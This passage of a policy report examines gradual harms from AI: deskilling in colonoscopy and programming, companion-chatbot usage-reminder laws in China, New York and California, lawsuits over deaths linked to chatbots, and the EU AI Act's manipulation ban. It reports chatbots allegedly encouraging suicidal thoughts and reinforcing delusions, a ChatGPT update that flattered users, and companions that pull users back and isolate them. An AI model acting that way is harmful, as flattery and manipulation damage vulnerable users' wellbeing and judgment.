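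But the participants chose these habits themselves. People who ask about concepts may already be more curious or better programmers, so teaching others to do it might not raise their scores as much. Evidence on the tool's design is firmer because researchers can assign people to different versions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews randomized evidence in which math students did 48 percent better with an AI tutor but 17 percent worse once they lost it. A version that gave only hints left no detectable deficit.

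AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session raised the test scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. The advantage remained a week later. Some students with AI may have broken the rules on the first test, which would exaggerate the early result.

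Participants in the programming trial took the quiz right after a single session of about half an hour, so the trial cannot show whether a programmer who delegates to AI every day for a year falls further behind or catches up. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Skill grew more slowly among users whose practice records showed stronger signs of relying on AI, except among those linked to the teams of two elite competitions. The data are observational, but they are consistent with the idea that competitions without AI select people who kept doing their own practice.

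### A proposal to monitor gradual failures in hospitals

Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026) propose in *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* that hospitals track harm from repeated small shifts in diagnosis, training or clinicians' behavior. P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. P(harm) is the estimated probability that a patient encounter involving AI leads to an adverse outcome of at least a chosen severity within a chosen time. Hospitals would estimate P(harm) separately for each workflow and model version, have independent reviewers judge the cases, and adjust for how ill the patients were.

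The proposal covers four pathways to harm within a hospital's own services and a less developed fifth that runs across institutions:

- AI and clinicians disagree about complex patients.
- Clinicians accept a computer's suggestion too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.
- Clinicians lose skills, or trainees never develop them.
- Consumer AI misjudges how urgently someone needs care.
- Many hospitals depend on the same vendor or model, and it fails in all of them together.

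Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker describe each pathway as a hypothesis to monitor, not as proof of general harm, because the evidence is early and often comes from past records or invented cases. This description fits the evidence on colonoscopy. They also say they do not aim to slow beneficial AI, and they declare their commercial interests, which include Loaiza-Bonilla's equity in Massive Bio and AEQUIS AI, both of which he co-founded.

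Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker say that determining how much of a harm AI caused requires a valid comparison. The rate of harm alone is not enough. If detection had also fallen by 4 points that winter at similar Polish clinics without the software, AI would account for at most 2 points of the 6-point drop.

The definition of P(harm) can miss lost skill because it counts only encounters that involve AI, and the Polish decline was largest when the software was off. A hospital that reviewed only AI-assisted colonoscopies would record the 25.3 percent detection rate but miss the 22.4 percent rate in unaided ones. To catch lost skill, it would also have to follow the unaided work of clinicians who normally use AI.

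Monitoring for lost skill would require a lot of unaided work. A statistical test needs about 820 unaided colonoscopies before AI is adopted and as many after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each before and 34 after, so a few months of monitoring could detect lost skill across a group of clinics, but not in an individual doctor.

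### A baseline, practice and a price

A rule against skill loss has to apply before workers start using AI, because measuring the loss requires records of how they performed beforehand. Without records from the autumn of 2021, the Polish clinics would have seen only that doctors did better with AI than without it. Once every clinic has adopted the software, nobody can collect such records.

Trainees who have always worked with AI have no earlier unaided performance for comparison, so they need a fixed standard. *Training future endoscopists* suggests setting benchmarks for finding polyps unaided before trainees get the software, and *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting AI tools until clinicians have basic competence. Waiting has a drawback, though, because the less experienced doctors were the ones who gained from the software in Norway. In *The implementation of computer-aided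 detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees taught with AI did better in later colonoscopies, although the study included only six doctors.

Regular practice without AI is the obvious way to preserve a skill, but nobody knows how much is enough. The Polish doctors worked without the software in 47 percent of their procedures after it was introduced. If AI caused the decline, alternating days did not prevent it, and longer breaks might be necessary. Practicing without AI can also harm patients. If the software raises detection by 5 percentage points, one patient in 20 who has an unaided colonoscopy leaves with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with the software.

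Practice without AI is hard to enforce where workers control their own tools. In an early pilot for the programming trial, 35 percent of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check compliance through screen recordings. A hospital can switch off its detection software, but an employer would have to watch its programmers closely to keep them from using AI.

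Someone also has to decide how much loss of skill to accept in exchange for a better average result. Suppose a clinic's doctors find adenomas in 28 percent of patients before it adopts AI. Afterward they find them in 33 percent with the software and 22 percent without it, a combination of the American gain and the Polish loss. If the software is available for 95 percent of procedures, the average detection rate is 0.95 × 33 + 0.05 × 22, or about 32.5 percent, and patients as a whole are better off. If it is available for only half, the average is 27.5 percent, and they are slightly worse off. The average equals the original 28 percent when the software is available for about 55 percent of procedures.

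By that calculation, a clinic with reliable software could let its doctors' unaided skill decline. In his interview with GI & Hepatology News, Jason Dominitz, who led the veterans' study, compared the software to blind-spot indicators in cars. He said drivers may become more accident-prone without the indicators, but the technology may prevent accidents.

The average leaves out two harms. An outage or a faulty update could simultaneously affect every doctor who uses the same product, as in Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker's fifth pathway. People also need the skill while the tool is working, because a doctor who has stopped searching for adenomas won't notice the ones the software misses. Similarly, the programmers with AI were weakest at finding errors in code. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes this argument for ultrasound operators but acknowledges that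 there is no direct evidence of deskilling among them.

A regulator could set a minimum level of unaided performance that applies however good the results with AI are. Colonoscopy already has recommended detection rates, and the veterans' study used a benchmark of 40 percent. A hospital could apply such a benchmark to unaided procedures and require retraining when results fall below it, pooling data over years or across doctors to get reliable numbers. Programming has no equivalent benchmark, so Shen and Tamkin had to write a quiz for one library. A score on that quiz does not show whether someone can safely check AI-written code.

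## Companion chatbots: usage reminders in China, New York and California

China, New York and California now require companion chatbots to interrupt long sessions with a reminder, after two hours in China and three in the two US states. The laws regulate time rather than emotional dependence, for which there is no agreed test. The reminders are the closest thing in AI law to a daily exposure limit such as OSHA's noise rule, which is also based on hours of exposure. They are much weaker than that rule because users can dismiss the message and carry on.

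### Which chatbots the laws cover

New York acted first, with a law that took effect on November 5, 2025 (Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (State of New York, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions unprompted and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these features with "and", so a chatbot that never raises a user's feelings on its own may fall outside the law. Systems that a company designs and markets mainly for efficiency, research or technical help are exempt.

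California's definition is wider. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet "a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it may not exempt ChatGPT, which people use to write spreadsheets and also to talk about their marriages. The trade group TechNet wanted general-purpose models left out, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, rejected this because people also form intense attachments to them.

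Five Chinese agencies adopted their interim measures on April 10, 2026, and these took effect on July 15. The law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

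That leaves it unclear whether the rules cover a general chatbot when a user confides in it. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe a proposal that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing made while the rules were still a draft. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system detects the user's emotions, it changes its replies based on what it detects, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. The final measures contain no such test. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Xiamen University legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) object that "emotional interaction" is still too abstract to tell companies who has to comply.

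The scope of these rules matters because gradual harm also occurs outside companion apps. In the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell when people gave up assistants they had used mostly for work.

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the time reminder | All users | Users the company knows are minors | All users |
| When | At the start of use (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | At least every three hours | Every two hours |
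| What the reminder must convey | The user is not talking to a human | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | Watch how long you have been using it |
| Duty when a user shows signs of dependence | None | None | A prominent notice that an AI generated the content |
| Who enforces the law | The state attorney general | People whom a violation has injured | Government agencies |
| Penalty | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Warnings, suspension of the service, fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

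The largest Chinese fine equals two days of New York's maximum daily penalty. But Chinese regulators can also shut a service down, and app stores there must check that companion apps have completed the required safety assessments.

### How China softened its draft

China is the only one of the three that requires companies to act when a user seems dependent. Under its measures, a company that finds a user tending toward excessive dependence or addiction must remind that user, for example with a pop-up, that an AI generated the content. Separately, it must remind every user of the time after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the two-hour reminder as a duty only toward users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the measures does not link that reminder to dependence.

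The draft of December 2025 was stricter, as the translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* shows.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Assess how dependent users are and take "necessary measures to intervene" in cases of addiction | Have the ability to warn of excessive dependence, and show the notice about AI content |
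| Two hours of use | Remind the user to suspend use | Remind the user to watch the time |
| Suicide or self-harm | A human operator takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company steps in with help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance on healthy use and prominent risk warnings |

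The remaining duty relies on a company noticing dependence, which the measures do not define. Existing questionnaires may miss dependent users. In a survey described below, young American chatbot users who considered themselves dependent on AI still disagreed, on average, with the statements in standard scales of AI dependence. Behavioral signs would flag too many conversations, because most of the companion conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied contained at least one such sign.

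Officials and scholars in China acknowledge that the details are unsettled. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute called for standards to support the regulations. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance said in an interview for Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that issues still needing attention include how emotional addiction works and how far a platform should intervene.

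### What a reminder can do

All three laws rely partly on telling people that a chatbot is not human. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun argue in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) that this works because users who clearly know they are talking to a machine are much less likely to become emotionally dependent on it. The lawyers cite no evidence for this.

The theory fits some cases, such as that of a Belgian man who, according to the California Assembly analysis, came to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person before he took his own life. It does not fit Allan Brooks, who knew he was talking to an AI, so a notice saying so would have given him no new information. If New York's rule had covered his conversations, he would have seen the notice five times in 14 hours of talking without a break.

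A reminder to take a break can work even on someone who understands that they are talking to an AI. Only California requires that message, and only for minors. None of the three laws requires the chatbot to stop or to change how it responds after the reminder. A companion that displays a pop-up about the time and then asks the user an affectionate question would comply in New York and California. It might not comply in China, where the measures forbid companies to cater excessively to users in ways that induce dependence and damage their real relationships.

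### Rules that one conversation can break

The strictest parts of these laws deal with acute harm. New York prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to a crisis service. California bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless the company maintains such a protocol and publishes its details. If the company knows a user is a minor, California also requires it to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. China bans content that encourages or glorifies suicide.

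An inspector can check rules like these in an afternoon by opening an account, typing an alarming sentence and recording the reply, without adding up months of use. The rules leave some room for argument, since "reasonable" measures are not a fixed limit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that it was unclear what would count as a sufficient suicide protocol, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which analyzed the March 2025 version of the bill.

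China also bans one source of gradual harm outright. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or other simulated intimate relationships. As with the ban on lead in gasoline, regulators did not need to find a safe dose. The ban will also affect some teenagers whom a companion was helping. Geopolitechs gives the hypothetical case of a 16-year-old whose virtual companion of several years is their only outlet for stress, and whose parent has the whole chat history erased. The draft measures would have let guardians demand this. The final measures do not, but they let parents block particular characters.

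A rule for minors works only if companies know who is a minor. China requires users to give their age when they register and companies to take effective steps to identify minors. California's duties toward minors apply when a company "knows" a user is a minor, which gives the company an incentive not to find out. But TechNet objected that age verification is expensive and intrudes on everyone's privacy.

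California's reporting duties also focus on acute harm. From July 2027, companies there must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their suicide protocols, but not how long people use their products or how many users seem dependent. China, by contrast, requires a company to carry out a safety assessment when it launches a companion service, and again at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service, and provincial regulators review the reports every year. Regulators would need such figures to limit accumulated use, though the measures don't require companies to publish them.

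### Where two and three hours come from

OSHA can explain its noise limits with studies of hearing loss, and the EPA can trace a reference dose to a particular experiment, but the chatbot laws contain no comparable reasoning for their reminder intervals. The Chinese measures state general aims but give no reason for choosing two hours, and New York's statute does not explain its three-hour interval. The two California committee analyses discuss the risk of addiction at length but do not justify the three-hour interval they describe.

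Lawmakers may have borrowed the numbers from one another. California's bill already contained a three-hour reminder in March 2025, two months after New York legislators proposed theirs. Singer and Sheehan note that Chinese policy experts follow US regulation closely and often adapt what they find useful, and suggest that the similarities between the Chinese and Californian rules might not be a coincidence.

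An arbitrary time threshold is easier to defend when reaching it only triggers a reminder. If three hours is too strict, some users see a few unnecessary pop-ups. Waiting for the right number would take years, because the trials of repeated chatbot use have not tested different amounts of daily use. But users may reasonably assume that a session shorter than two hours is safe, and companies may tell them so. The EPA pairs its action level for lead in water with a health goal of zero, but none of the chatbot laws has an equivalent.

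### The hour as a unit

An exposure limit should give the most warnings to the people with the most exposure. The table applies the reminders to four invented users.

| Pattern of use | Hours a week | Two-hour reminders a week | Three-hour reminders a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session of 3 hours 30 minutes on Saturday | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 hour 50 minutes every evening | 12.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten 15-minute chats every day | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
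| 2 hours 50 minutes every evening | 19.8 | 7 | 0 |

Of the four invented users, only the one with the least exposure would get a reminder under the three-hour rule. New York's notice at the start of use would reach all four. Ordinary users can also miss the three-hour reminder. The Assembly analysis cites an estimate that people on Character.AI spend about two hours a day there. At that rate, a user would accumulate 730 hours in a year without ever triggering it. Some volunteers in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues became attached after far less use than that.

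The noise rule avoids this mistake by adding up separate periods over the whole day. The chatbot laws count only continuous use, and none of them specifies how long a pause must be to end a session, so a company could restart the count after five minutes of inactivity.

The chatbot laws also apply to each service separately. Someone who spends 90 minutes with one companion and then 90 with another receives no reminder from either, whereas the EPA adds together pesticide exposure from food and tap water. The chatbot laws count every hour equally, whereas the noise rule gives louder hours more weight. An hour with one of the warm chatbots in the British trial would count the same as an hour with a cold one, although the warm ones produced more attachment.

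*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, August 2026) is the best direct test of session length. It surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. Participants rated how much they agreed that they were dependent on AI, and 74 agreed somewhat or strongly. The study compared these 74 with the other 216 on four measures of time.

| Measure | People who felt dependent | Everyone else |
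|---|---|---|
| How often they used chatbots | Several times a day | Several times a week |
| How their use had changed | Increased a lot | Increased a little |
| How long a single session lasted | No significant difference | |
| How long ago they started | No significant difference | |

Milton and colleagues point out that their findings conflict with laws that treat long sessions as a sign of problematic use. People who felt dependent described using a chatbot constantly, in short bursts and for everything. One needed to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. These habits match those of the invented user in the table who has ten 15-minute chats and gets no time reminder anywhere.

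The study has limits that matter for companion laws. Participants reported their own use, and feeling dependent is different from being harmed. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so a study of Character.AI users might find that long sessions matter more. The researchers counted only differences that were both statistically significant and large, so they would have missed a modest difference in session length. Because they surveyed people only once, they could not tell whether rising use led to dependence or followed from it.

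Even so, the result fits the deactivation trial, where daily minutes of use barely predicted who gained from stopping. However, duration seemed to matter in the trial but not in the survey.

Frequency of use and its change over time would be easy to regulate. A company already records when each session starts, so it could compare a person's weekly sessions with their average a few months earlier without reading the conversations. A rule might require a reminder, or an offer of a usage limit, when the count has doubled. This would also flag many harmless cases, such as a student in exam season, so it should lead to nothing harsher than a message until someone has tested whether rapid growth predicts harm.

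### China's limits on gaming

For video games, China has gone well beyond reminders. Under a 2019 rule, minors could play online games for 90 minutes on most days and longer on holidays. In 2021 the government cut this to an hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Such a limit is much closer to the noise rule than a pop-up is, because the game has to lock the player out.

Zendle and colleagues (2023) compared play records from before and after the 2019 rule and found no evidence that heavy play became less common. Minors could have borrowed adults' accounts, or game companies could have enforced the rule poorly. The records did not distinguish minors from adults, so unchanged play by adults could also have masked a real fall among minors. The study did not examine the stricter 2021 rule.

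Still, if a mandatory cap had no visible effect on heavy play, a dismissible chatbot reminder is unlikely to do more. Heavy users are also the most likely to have learned to click it away. The chatbot measures do require a special mode for minors in which users can choose time limits, but they set no maximum time.

### Duties without a number

One alternative is to regulate how companies design chatbots instead of how long people use them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favors a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. A company under such a duty would have to show that it had looked for signs of dependence and responded sensibly, not just that its pop-up appeared on time. This suits gradual harm because a court could examine features that affect users over many sessions, such as memory or messages that draw people back.

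California's bill originally contained a narrower duty of this kind. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The Assembly analysis gives the example of a chatbot that sends an absent user the message "I miss you". The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the provision.

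The Electronic Frontier Foundation replied that this was a blanket restriction on speech, and that chatbot addiction was not clearly serious enough to justify stopping adults from using chatbots that work this way. Before passing the bill, the legislature removed the provision and the requirement for independent audits, and limited the three-hour reminder to known minors. California had reason to be cautious, since by April 2025 a court had blocked its 2024 law against "addictive feeds" for children while a challenge went ahead.

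The free-speech objection is weaker against a duty that targets a company's purpose. China's measures forbid companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or induce addiction. In principle an American law could do the same, with internal documents and test results as evidence. The harder problem with a duty of care is that companies would not know what "reasonable" required until courts had decided a number of cases, and small companies might respond by removing useful features.

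The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, prefers narrow safeguards and tools for parents. This approach avoids most of the vagueness and does not restrict adults. China already requires tools that let parents receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use and limit spending. These can help when a parent is watching, but they do nothing for an adult who lives alone. Brooks was an adult, as were the participants in the trials that found effects on loneliness and social satisfaction.

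董 and 汪 propose something between these positions. They criticize China's measures for sorting users only by age, which overlooks adults with mental illness. They suggest that companies assess users before offering highly immersive features, much as a financial firm checks whether an investment suits a client. Users at high risk might lose access to some functions, those at moderate risk would face time limits or stronger warnings, and companies would reassess users whose behavior changed. This is the only proposal that sets different limits for more vulnerable people, as the EPA does when it applies its children's factor. It would also require companies to collect health information from people who came for companionship. 董 and 汪 acknowledge this danger and would forbid companies to use the results for advertising or pricing.

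### Proving gradual harm in court

Only California lets users sue to enforce its companion law. TechNet warned that a glitch in the three-hour notice could expose a company to lawsuits. At $1,000 per violation, failing to remind 10,000 minors once could cost $10 million. But each plaintiff must have suffered an injury "as a result of" the violation. A teenager would have to show that a reminder would have prevented the harm, which is hard when nobody has shown that reminders work.

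Families have relied on older law instead. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company, alleging that her son had become deeply attached to the chatbot and that it had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss the case. According to 段 and colleagues, the court did not accept that the First Amendment automatically protects a language model's output. It also allowed claims about defects in the app's design to proceed under product liability law, which also covers faulty cars and appliances.

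That ruling suits claims of cumulative harm, because a plaintiff who challenges a chatbot's design can point to what the product did over months, rather than to particular messages that may each look acceptable. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death, since a court considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The parties have since settled, according to Singer and Sheehan, so no jury will decide that question in this case.

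In December 2025 Emily Lyons sued OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced his paranoid delusions. According to 董 and 汪, he was 56 and had a long history of alcohol abuse, self-harm and mental illness. OpenAI will probably argue that these caused the deaths. Several more suits became part of the combined California proceeding over ChatGPT and mental health.

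The plaintiffs face the attribution problem that Li and colleagues describe, but the law does not require a single cause. In California, for example, a defendant can be liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if other factors contributed. Chatbot plaintiffs also have better records than most. A grieving parent may have every message, with its date and time, while a farmworker with Parkinson's disease cannot produce a log of every exposure to chlorpyrifos.

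Evidence from population studies is much less helpful. A plaintiff in a US civil case generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. In cases about toxic exposure, some courts have asked whether the exposure at least doubled the risk, because of a simple formula:

Share of exposed cases due to the exposure = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

If an exposure doubles a risk, half of the cases among exposed people would not have happened without it. Chlorpyrifos is associated with 2.5 times the risk of Parkinson's disease, so if the association is causal, 60 percent of the cases among exposed people are due to it. In the earlier extrapolation from the deactivation trial, 50,000 in a million users of AI assistants were severely lonely, and 40,500 would be without the assistants. The relative risk is about 1.23, so 19 percent of the severe loneliness among users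 would be due to AI.

On those assumptions, assistants would have made 9,500 people in every million severely lonely. But any one of the 50,000 could show only a 19 percent chance of being among them, so all 50,000 would lose in court if the statistics were their only evidence. Transcripts can raise that probability for someone whose chatbot urged them to avoid their friends, but not for someone who only asked an assistant the questions they used to ask a colleague. Lawsuits are therefore likely to concentrate on cases that end in a death or a breakdown, leaving small, widespread losses to regulators.

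## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation that harms over time

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans manipulative AI systems that are likely to cause significant harm, including harm that builds up slowly. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is more than a thousand times the largest fine under China's companion rules. The ban is a stronger tool against gradual harm than a usage reminder, but a regulator has to prove every element of it, and gradual harm makes most of them hard to prove.

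The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and Article 5 bans the practices at the top level outright. *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices* lists ten of them, including two that a recent amendment bans from December 2026. The most relevant to gradual harm are manipulation of anyone, covered by Article 5(1)(a), and exploitation of people who are vulnerable for particular reasons, covered by Article 5(1)(b). Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025.

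Neither provision mentions time, but recital 29 refers to significant harm "including harms that may be accumulated over time" (European Commission, *Recital 29*). Recitals are explanatory passages that precede the articles and help courts interpret them. A company therefore can't defend itself just by pointing out that no single conversation did any damage.

### What a regulator has to prove

| Element | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploitation |
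|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Marketing, supplying or using an AI system | The same |
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distorted behavior | The person's ability to make an informed decision is appreciably worse, and they decide something they otherwise would not have | A material change in behavior, with no need to show a less informed decision |
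| Significant harm | Actual or reasonably likely, to that person, someone else or a group | Actual or reasonably likely, to that person or someone else |
| Causal link | A plausible chain from technique to behavior to harm | A plausible chain from exploitation to behavior to harm |

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained how it reads these elements in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

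Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, for example through images that flash by too quickly to notice. Deceptive techniques use false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques are aimed at influencing people in ways that undermine their free choice, but despite the name, no human has to intend this. The Commission says a system can learn manipulation from its training data or from the ratings people give its replies. That interpretation could cover an update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter users partly because it was trained on their ratings. The Commission makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation if the company took suitable precautions.

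To judge whether a system distorts behavior, the Commission borrows a test from consumer law, where a regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to sway an average consumer. If a system tailors its influence to one person, the regulator may consider the effect on that person instead. The timing of the harm doesn't matter, as long as the harm is reasonably likely. The Commission gives addiction-like behavior as an example of delayed harm.

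### How the Commission weighs harm

The Act does not define "significant harm", so the Commission suggests five considerations.

| Consideration | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Severity | Observable effects, including combinations of physical, psychological and financial harm |
| Context and cumulative effects | The existing situation and the combined effect of several actions |
| Scale and intensity | How many people the system affects, and how strongly |
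| Vulnerability | Harm that is minor for most adults may be unacceptable for children, older people or people with disabilities |
| Duration and reversibility | Lasting or irreversible harm usually qualifies; brief, reversible harm may not, unless it happens frequently |

Several of these favor a case about gradual harm. The European Commission also notes that psychological harms "may accumulate over time and may not be immediately apparent", but adds that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". This is a serious obstacle for cases about diffuse harm, because many small effects would not be enough.

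How a regulator describes the evidence could therefore decide the outcome. In the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, the average change in loneliness was too small for any individual to notice. But extrapolated to a million users, it implies thousands more cases of severe loneliness, each of which could well count as significant harm. A regulator would do better to present the number of severe cases, though a company could challenge the assumptions behind it.

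The Commission also considers benefits when it assesses harm, so the ban is less absolute than it looks. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm because the long-term health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort.

The ban also does not cover lawful persuasion, which gives people accurate information, is open about its aims and leaves them free to decide. A language-learning app may even use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree. Personalized advertising is not manipulative in itself. Sycophancy is harder to classify because a flattering chatbot may have no hidden aim, but its user may still mistake automatic agreement for an honest judgment.

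### A companion that slowly isolates its user

Suppose a 34-year-old woman moves to a new city and starts talking to a companion chatbot every evening. It remembers what she says, messages her when she is away and agrees with her complaints about her friends. After a year she has stopped calling them, sleeps badly and has depression. A national regulator investigates the company under Article 5(1)(a).

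The conduct is easy to prove because the company supplies the chatbot in the EU. The best evidence of the technique would be internal documents showing that the company trained the chatbot to prolong conversations, or knew that messages such as "I miss you" brought back users who were trying to leave. Without them, the company could say that the chatbot is simply friendly.

Both a regulator and a company could cite the Commission's examples. To illustrate psychological harm, the Commission describes a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent and potentially suicidal. It considers another companion app, made more engaging by its human-like design, lawful if serious harm, unhealthy attachment and dependency are not reasonably likely. The two apps could have identical features, so in practice the regulator might have to prove the harmful effect to show that the design was manipulative.

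Distorted behavior is harder to establish. The woman made hundreds of small choices to stay home, and the regulator would have to show that the chatbot impaired her ability to make them. Nobody recorded how often she saw friends before she downloaded the app. Existing research is of limited help. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots increased attachment, but the company could reply that participants' emotional and social health did not measurably change after a month.

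Her depression would probably count as significant harm, but a slight increase in loneliness probably would not. The case is most likely to fail on causation. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as depression caused by events in a user's personal life, so the company would blame the move.

The company could not avoid responsibility by not looking for dependence, because the test is what it could reasonably have foreseen. Each new study that links a design feature to dependence makes ignorance a weaker defense. But the Commission encourages companies to take precautions such as clear disclosure and user controls, so the company could cite usage reminders like those in China as evidence of care.

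A regulator can rely on evidence that a chatbot is reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm, whereas a woman seeking damages for depression has to prove that the chatbot caused it. Population studies, which are of little use to an individual plaintiff in a US court, could therefore help to decide a regulator's case.

Article 5(1)(b) would not help this woman. The Commission does not treat loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, since anyone can be lonely. If she were 14, the provision would cover her because of her age, and the regulator would not have to prove that she made less informed decisions. The Commission also recommends precaution where children are at risk. One of its examples is a human-like system that fosters unhealthy emotional attachment in children.

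Some gradual harms fall outside these two bans because they involve no manipulation. Detection software that weakens a doctor's unaided skill does not manipulate the doctor, and an assistant that replaces conversations with colleagues may not manipulate anyone. Severe harms can fall outside the bans for a similar reason. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concluded that the bans do not cover systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, because such systems do not manipulate the victims' behavior.

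### A high bar and a late start

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds that the ban has "a high threshold, including some highly subjective elements". One of these is influence on a person's values and opinions, which the Commission includes but regulators may struggle to assess.

The Commission deliberately set a high threshold for the ban. It reasons that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and lead to the highest fines. This is fair for a total ban, but it leaves a gap unless lighter duties apply just below that threshold, as they do under the noise rule.

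Enforcement has barely begun. The bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from August 2, 2026. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and anyone may complain to them. Member states had to designate these authorities by August 2025, but the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In its May 2026 review, the Commission reported a lack of practical experience with the bans and said a fuller evaluation would have to wait.

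The same review used evidence that can miss gradual harm. To look for gaps in the law, the Commission examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that draws mostly on media coverage, which rarely includes people who gradually lose touch with their friends. About 30 percent of the incidents seemed relevant enough for closer study, and about two thirds of those raised questions about banned practices.

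The Commission also considered software for independent learning and decided that most such systems did not pose a high risk, partly because the Commission had found no incidents. However, a student's failure to develop a skill over three years would not show up as an incident.

### What falls below the ban

The next level of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, which companies may sell if they meet strict requirements. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment and education. The European Commission found that most self-help chatbots do not fit any of these uses, with exceptions such as chatbots that recognize emotions.

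Adding companion chatbots to the Act's list of high-risk uses would be difficult. The Commission can add a use only if it belongs to one of the list's eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. It does not have to review the areas until August 2028. In the meantime, it plans to monitor companion chatbots and collect evidence. The providers' main remaining duty under the Act is to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

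This approach judges systems one at a time. Suppose someone uses a companion app, a general assistant and a personalized video feed, and each makes them slightly more isolated. All three could be lawful, and the classification does not require anyone to add up their effects, whereas the EPA adds up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, water and the home.

Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) calls a broader version of this problem a "blind spot". In *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), the agency argues that lawful AI products can cause harm through repetition and scale. It distinguishes risks to the information people receive, to how they interpret it and to what they do. For example, someone who pauses on weight-loss videos may see increasingly extreme ones and less medical advice, even though no single video is the problem.

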